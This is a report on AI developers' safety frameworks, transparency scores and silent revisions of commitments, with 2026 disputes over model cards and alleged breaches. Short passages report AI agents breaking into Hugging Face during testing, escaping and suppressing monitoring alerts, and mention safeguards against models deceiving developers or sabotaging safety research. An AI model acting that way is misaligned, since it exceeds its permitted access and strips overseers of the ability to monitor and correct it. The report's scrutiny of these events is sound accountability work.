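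The researchers asked each company to submit a report on its practices. Seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers collected public information, using AI agents to help search. They then discussed the scores with the companies, which could clarify their practices or publish more information.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95 in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

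Part of the fall comes from harder questions. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, this was the first edition to change the original items, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the team made several of them harder to satisfy. The list of companies also changed, and low scorers such as xAI were included for the first time. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which stricter questions could easily explain.

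But OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, and the new questions probably don't account for all of that. Mistral submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of its fall. AI21 Labs clearly disclosed less. It published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but none of the three in 2025. So disclosure did decline at some companies, though the 18-point drop in the average exaggerates how much.

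The index provides some evidence that outside attention changes what companies do. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items each, and some set up internal procedures to prepare their reports. These changes involved disclosure rather than safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers, so a company can raise its score by giving a few employees time to answer questions.

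The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which perhaps ask for more paperwork than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from an excellent one. If unravelling worked here, the most careful of the five would have published far more to distinguish itself.

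Most companies published tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well for that reason alone, so readers can be unable to interpret the scores even when a developer reports all of them.

### How firmly the frameworks bind their authors

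A company can publish a rule that has little force. Alibaba's usage policy restricts what people may do with its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention the policy, and Alibaba releases most of the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use and modify them. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides usage restrictions.

Safety frameworks are meant to bind developers, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how firmly they do. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

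One criterion is whether the company has an executive responsible for risk. Other high-risk industries use such officers to prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because its framework describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it much. The other eight companies scored zero.

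Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This result is useful even if a nuclear plant is not a fair comparison for an AI company, because every practice counted in the 54 per cent already appears in at least one AI developer's framework.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best existing practices combined |
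|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can copy practices from other industries. Even the best combined score for analysis is low, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks.

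Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which leaves the decision with the company, and it isn't clear who would make it. Several companies measure the risk from their models relative to competitors' models, so if every company relaxes its safeguards, each can still claim to add little risk. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" with no way to measure them.

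California law may give companies a reason to keep their commitments this vague. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company that doesn't pause is at much greater risk of a fine if it wrote "we will pause" than if it wrote "we may consider pausing." Legislators who rely on companies' own promises should expect lawyers to edit them to reduce this risk, although Stelling and colleagues don't show that any company chose its words for this reason.

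The criteria come from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, so a company that manages risk in some other way may lose marks. Three of the proposal's authors also worked on this study. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that practice may differ from the text. A company might, for example, have a powerful risk officer whom its framework never mentions. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore doesn't show how much of the necessary safety work it does.

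The scores are also dated, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have all issued new versions of their documents since the study appeared in December 2025.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than the frameworks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. It then gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, graded the companies from A to F in each area, and wrote a justification. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

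The news site Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than C− in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's.

The evidence came from public documents and research, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them, and a low grade for any of them may partly reflect the missing answers.

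The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel that considered such risks remote might have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers choose the safety controls themselves. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, but one customer's controls don't stop somebody else from downloading the same model and running it without any.

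A company's overall safety grade can rise even as the company weakens a specific commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64 on a scale where an A is worth 4, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that their scores rose to 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 in 2026. Yet the 2026 reviewers found that all three companies, and Meta, had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. In an overall score, more testing or better disclosure can offset a weaker pledge.

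The Future of Life Institute wants to create reputational pressure by making safety practices visible and comparable. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey for its index was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He is claiming that publication produces safety work, but his institute publishes the index, and the only evidence he gave was that more companies now answer the survey.

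Scores on safety benchmarks can rise without any safety work, even though they look like firmer evidence than policies because they come from running the model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether these benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely the models' safety benchmark results followed it. On many safety benchmarks, the more capable models scored higher. A developer could therefore train a larger model and announce its higher score as progress on safety.

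The 2026 index still uses benchmarks, crediting Alibaba for unexpectedly strong results and advising Mistral to improve weak ones. Whether a strong result deserves credit depends on the benchmark. A high score on a test that tracks general ability may show only that the model is powerful, which increases some risks.

### What changes between versions

A framework is of limited use as a promise if the company can loosen it without readers noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit, along with anything each company had written about its revisions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies.

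A commitment is any sentence in which the company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, so both "we will test" and "we may test" count. A change is material if it alters any of the following:

- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strong the obligation is, for example "will" or "may";
- what the company will disclose, and to whom;
- what happens as a result.

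Correcting a spelling mistake or dropping an item from a list that begins "for example" isn't a material change. Dropping an item from a list that begins "including" is a material change, because that list defines what the commitment covers.

Zhu classified each material change by how the company's own account of the revision described it. A change was announced if the account identified the change and its direction, partially announced if it named only the commitment or the group the commitment belonged to, and silent if it gave no sign of the change. In one partial case, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader learns that the timetable changed but not that the reviews became less frequent.

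The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account doesn't identify. It has two forms:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number that the company partly announced.

Zhu found 42 material changes between the first version of OpenAI's framework, in December 2023, and the second, in April 2025. OpenAI published a changelog with twelve entries, in which it announced 18 of the changes, partly announced 14 and did not mention the other 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 57 per cent (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24 per cent (10 of 42).

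In one changelog entry, OpenAI states that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. But the changelog doesn't list the removal of a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion.

The company provided an account for eight of the twelve pairs. The third column below shows the number of commitments that the company weakened, removed or moved to another document.

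| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Words in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% | 4,710 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% | 14,274 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% | 863 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% | 358 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% | 1,353 |
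| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% | 291 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% | 2,139 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% | 1,971 |

Across all eight, 64 per cent of material changes were silent under the strict reading and 30 per cent under the lenient one. Companies had identified about a third of all the changes only in general terms.

Longer explanations weren't reliably more complete. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its 2026 rewrite, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the strict rate was 67 per cent. Google DeepMind wrote 358 words about a smaller revision and did better. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but the relationship nearly disappears when counting items per change, and eight revisions are too few to be conclusive.

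A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, solves much of the problem. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the 2026 rewrite. Zhu checked one of the redlined revisions in full and found that the markings covered all five material changes. A reader relying only on Anthropic's written summaries would have missed two of those changes under the strict reading. Even with the redline, readers couldn't learn from Anthropic which direction those two changes went.

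xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. They contained 88 material changes, which Zhu left out of the overall rate because there was nothing to compare them with. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent. On the other hand, the overall rate also leaves out Anthropic's redlined revisions, whose silent rate is zero by definition, so the omissions don't all favour the companies.

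### Whether the promises are getting weaker

Of the 306 changes developers made to existing commitments across the twelve pairs, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Nine of the twelve pairs had more weakening than strengthening.

Some of these changes matter a great deal. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pausing training if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In 2024 the company replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account of its revisions. Google DeepMind once described a dangerous level of AI research ability as one that made progress "substantially" faster than in 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. It later dropped the doubling, replaced the dates with "historical rates", and announced that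 it had "sharpened" its definitions. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that progress had met the new definition than that it had doubled.

Meta changed its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number, so two readers could have different documents with the same name. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the revision removed models that only match them.

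But the figure of 75 per cent leaves out 173 entirely new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakened ones make up about 48 per cent of all material changes. This lower figure is probably too generous, since Zhu's method gives a new promise to publish a summary the same weight as a lost promise to halt a release. The method also counts dropping a test that no longer works as a weakening, though doing so may be sensible.

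Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one. Under the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, because a decoupled organisation would advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens.

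That explanation rests on a small difference that chance could easily produce. Under the lenient reading, companies did not mention 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings. They were more likely to be vague about a weakening, as Microsoft was about its review timetable, than about a strengthening. Zhu makes no claim about motive. The vagueness could be deliberate, but it could also happen because employees who write a changelog remember the improvements they worked on.

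### How far to trust the silent revision figures

Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. Claude models did the first round of coding, and other runs of Claude checked it. No other person coded the documents independently. Different Claude models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had read the documents separately. Claude is also made by Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 42 per cent of the changes counted in the overall rate. There is no sign that this affected the results, but an independent human coder could check.

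The coders disagreed most about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's decisions on whether a company had announced a change, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The measure's inventor considers 0.667 the minimum even for tentative conclusions.

The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. Most of these corrections favoured the companies, which is somewhat reassuring about Zhu's neutrality, but another careful reader could probably change the lenient rate again. The finding that companies fail to clearly identify a large share of changes is much more reliable than either exact percentage.

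The rate also depends on how finely the text is divided. Three related changes that a company describes in one vague sentence can count as three partial announcements or as one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. Nobody has applied the method to documents from other industries, such as banks' risk policies, so there is no way to tell whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing changes.

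Current law may make little difference. California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general explanation. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it tightens or loosens the framework. Otherwise an auditor who starts from the latest version will check the company only against the loosened promises.

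### What a high score can show

Anthropic received the highest score in a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues and the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index. In both months, its biological-weapons classifiers were not running on some contractor traffic, a gap Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Neither group could have known this, because both relied mainly on published documents and the companies' own answers. The high scores were evidence that Anthropic had published more detailed commitments than its competitors, which remained true after the gap became public.

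Low scores are also limited evidence of a company's safety practice. xAI tied for last on transparency, failed the panel's grading and did not explain its revisions. Customers have good reason not to rely on its promises, but the company could still have safeguards it hasn't described. IBM's transparency score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than OpenAI's.

A company can earn most of the marks on the risk officer criterion by describing such an officer in detail, even if that person has never stopped a release. Perhaps no release needed to be stopped, or perhaps the chief executive overruled every objection. The framework would read the same in either case, and only the company's internal records of its release decisions could show which was true.

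## Checks of AI developers' claims and promises against what they did

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal records, so most people who check its promises compare them with other things it has published. They have found missing documents, weak arguments and at least one clear breach of a company's own rule. They have seldom been able to tell whether a company skipped safety work.

### The promises to the White House

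In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the 16 companies had kept them. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. They then reviewed hundreds of documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, including model cards, policies and research papers. Two researchers scored each question separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

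The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
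| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | 35% |
| Work on major social problems | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest score is misleading because companies that make no audio or images got full credit for marking them. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues give two figures for model-weight security because they score Palantir at zero in one place and 100 per cent in another.

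A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that keeps its model weights on isolated computers scores zero on security if it tells nobody, and it can score full marks by publishing a security policy that it ignores. Secrecy may be sensible here, since a detailed description of the security measures would help someone trying to steal the weights. The researchers also gave a company credit for a constructive step when its other actions undermined that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

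The scores therefore measure how much evidence of compliance a company has published. They also can't show whether the commitments changed what the company does, because it may have been testing its models the same way before it signed.

Public reporting is the exception, because the companies promised to publish, so not publishing could itself break the promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 may not have released a model that the commitment covered. The difference is still what we would expect from selective disclosure, since reporting capabilities also helps sell a model.

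### Late and missing cards

Under the White House commitments, companies promised to report on new models more powerful than those already available. At the Seoul summit in 2024, many of them also promised to be open about their risk assessments and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part. Since then, companies have released several models with late documentation or none.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Company's explanation |
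|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six-page card on 16 April, longer report in late June | A card was on its way, and a fuller report would accompany the final version |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card last updated on 20 August | xAI did not answer reporters' questions |
| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | No new card | It ran on a model that Google had already evaluated |

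Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). When the model card appeared, it didn't mention outside testers. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" 12 days later but didn't name them, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI then published a letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had checked its models, including this one (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It didn't say in that reply whether the institute had done so before the public could use the model.

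Google's defence depends partly on what counts as a release. Google called the early versions experimental or previews, and promised the fuller report for the final one. The lawmakers wanted the company to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible. That is the better definition for safety purposes, because people can misuse an accessible model even if its maker calls it a preview.

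OpenAI has a stronger case on GPT-4.1, because the company's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks and the White House promise covered only models that advanced the state of the art. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier, and a cheaper, slightly weaker model may reach more people than the best one.

A developer that publishes no model card may still have tested its model. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If unravelling works, readers should have assumed the worst, and Microsoft's *Grok 4* page for its cloud customers gives that assumption some support. Microsoft ran its own tests and found the model less aligned than others it offered, with a higher risk of harmful content.

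Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In 2026, its updated Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, a group that monitors developers' promises, asked about new evaluations, Google said the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations. Gallagher gives the Midas Project's account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She points out that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card a week later, and infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. She may be right, but some of the improvement could have come from Deep Think spending longer on each problem.

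### Whether the test results support the conclusion

A model card published on time can still contain a poor argument. In its 2025 *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI reported that its safety advisers had reviewed the tests and found that neither model reached the High threshold for biological and chemical capability. A model meets that threshold if it can meaningfully help novices to create known biological threats.

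OpenAI reported results on four sets of questions about biological knowledge and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It described the first set as nearly saturated because o3 did so well on it. On the other three, its models matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI's results look more like evidence of a dangerous capability than evidence against one. OpenAI didn't explain how the scores led to its conclusion, or what score would have changed it.

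The conclusion could still be correct. A novice who gets expert answers may lack the equipment, materials or manual skill to use them, and a written test doesn't measure any of these. If this was OpenAI's reasoning, it could have described a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model, and said how much improvement would count as crossing the threshold. Readers would then have known what the threshold was and could have disputed it.

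OpenAI changed its position on newer models within months. By late summer 2025, it said its most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and it relied on safeguards to make those models acceptable. OpenAI didn't say this about o3, but it fits the earlier statement that the models were close to having such capabilities.

Stein-Perlman makes similar complaints about the other leading developers. Google DeepMind cited six multiple-choice tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous weapons capabilities, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but that comparison is little evidence of safety if Opus 4 is dangerous.

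He also argues that developers often fail to get the best performance out of their models, which makes the models look safer than they are. One common reason is that a developer counts only the first attempt at each task. If a model succeeds 15 per cent of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

so a user who can check the answers and keep the best one has a much more capable tool than the single score suggests. Google DeepMind at first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts and reported about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the result on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman doesn't think Meta's model was actually dangerous, so Meta had reached a true conclusion from a bad test. He admits that he cherry-picked these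 examples, because outsiders have too little information for a systematic comparison.

Developers can make a sounder argument by admitting that their tests are inconclusive, because weak evidence can justify stronger protections but not a claim that a model is below a capability threshold. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents and singles out Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't established that the model crossed its weapons threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stronger protections.

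A threshold that triggers an expensive safeguard also gives a company a reason to find that its model hasn't reached it. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But we would expect such pressure from the break-even example, because the company itself judges whether it has to pay for the safeguard.

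### Complaints that developers broke their own frameworks

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. The company would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that was dishonest 71.9 per cent of the time on that test.

xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. The framework contained no such exception, as a commentator noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control may be greater with a model that carries out programming tasks on its own. This is about as clear a breach as the record contains, but it matters less for safety than it seems to. The same commentator considers the limit nearly meaningless, and xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking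 passed it with a score of 49 per cent. The framework had a means-ends gap before xAI opened a policy-practice gap as well.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex raised a legal question because California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI released the coding model in February 2026 and classed it as High for cybersecurity risk, its first model at that level. The company added safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced features, according to Fortune (2026).

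The Midas Project said the framework also required safeguards in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The company didn't believe that GPT-5.3-Codex could.

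Two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule from the start, but it published the clarification in the safety report for the model that this rule exempted from a safeguard. It based the exemption on its assessment of the model's long-range autonomy, though it conceded that it had no definitive test of that capability and was relying on substitutes.

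California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny that he was investigating, and the complaint isn't known to have led to a penalty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

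Two more complaints followed in 2026. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Johnston and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune (2026) that an internal model seemed to have reached Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised that at that level it would put certain safeguards in place before continuing development. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project said OpenAI had released its latest model, Astra, without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Neither complaint is known to have produced a ruling.

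The complainants are campaigners who want stricter rules, so their interpretations are worth checking against the frameworks. Still, the companies have rarely disputed the basic facts. xAI argued about which models its rule covered, and OpenAI argued about what its rule meant. Each company wrote its own rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and no outside body could settle the argument before the model was on sale.

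### What outsiders could check because developers had published it

Nearly all these criticisms depended on something a developer had chosen to publish. Nobody could have accused xAI of exceeding its dishonesty limit if it hadn't set one, and Stein-Perlman could question OpenAI's conclusion about o3 because OpenAI had reported the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with a proposed reporting standard, lists as one benefit of publication that other researchers can examine the methods and learn from them.

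The number of complaints against a company is a poor measure of its safety, because a developer that has promised nothing can't break a promise, and one that reports no test results can't publicly draw the wrong conclusion from them. OpenAI and Google appear often in these disputes partly because they have made many promises and released many models. If journalists treat each breach as a scandal but ignore companies with no framework, they give developers a reason to disclose less, as some companies do in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

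Some developers did publish more after criticism. Google added its line about outside testers and later produced a longer report. xAI released Grok 4 without a card but published one within about six weeks, and has since issued the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Criticism may not be the reason for the last of these, because California's law had taken effect by then. Cases where criticism led to more safety work are harder to find. Google's extra evaluations of Deep Think may be one, but Google mentioned them only after a second question and may have run them before anyone asked.

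Published assurances can also become evidence in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Pho (2026) had already reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to the attack.

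Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

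Before suing, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for information. His complaint says the company responded with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If that is accurate, Bonta asked for the records he needed to check OpenAI's published account, and OpenAI responded partly with that same account.

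## Three cases from 2026 in which documents and conduct can be compared

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both made large safety decisions on matters they had already written about. In three cases, enough is public to compare what the company wrote with what it did, and to guess what it would have done had it published nothing on the matter. Those guesses are the weakest part of the evidence, because nobody can observe, for example, how OpenAI would have handled the same model without a framework.

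### Anthropic withdraws a pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" if its safeguards didn't keep the risk acceptable. In the version of May 2025, it set out what it would do if a model needed stronger protection than it could immediately provide:

1. It could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or handing a dangerous subject to a weaker model.
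2. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the problem was the risk of theft, it would delete the model's weights.
3. It would check the abilities of any new model during training. If they matched those of the model it couldn't secure, "we will pause training until we have implemented" the necessary security.

Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to go beyond the first step. The pledge was also least definite for the most dangerous models. Anthropic expected to require a higher standard of protection for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but it hadn't yet written that standard.

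The rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic moved its most demanding measures into a set of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them.

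The remaining case is a close race against a careless competitor, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. In that situation it promises to explain in a risk report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and advocate for regulation, but it does not promise to delay. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in the decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

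The old pledge was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Both policies therefore let Anthropic continue in a race. The old one started from strong protections that Anthropic could relax if others were careless, whereas the new one starts from weaker protections that Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

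Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, it gives up the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were ambiguous too. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. A company that stopped on evidence like this would struggle to persuade governments or competitors that the rest of the industry should stop too.

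Anthropic also concluded that one company might be unable to provide some of the higher protections. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the unwritten standards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. According to Semafor, an executive put the competitive argument more bluntly, telling *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

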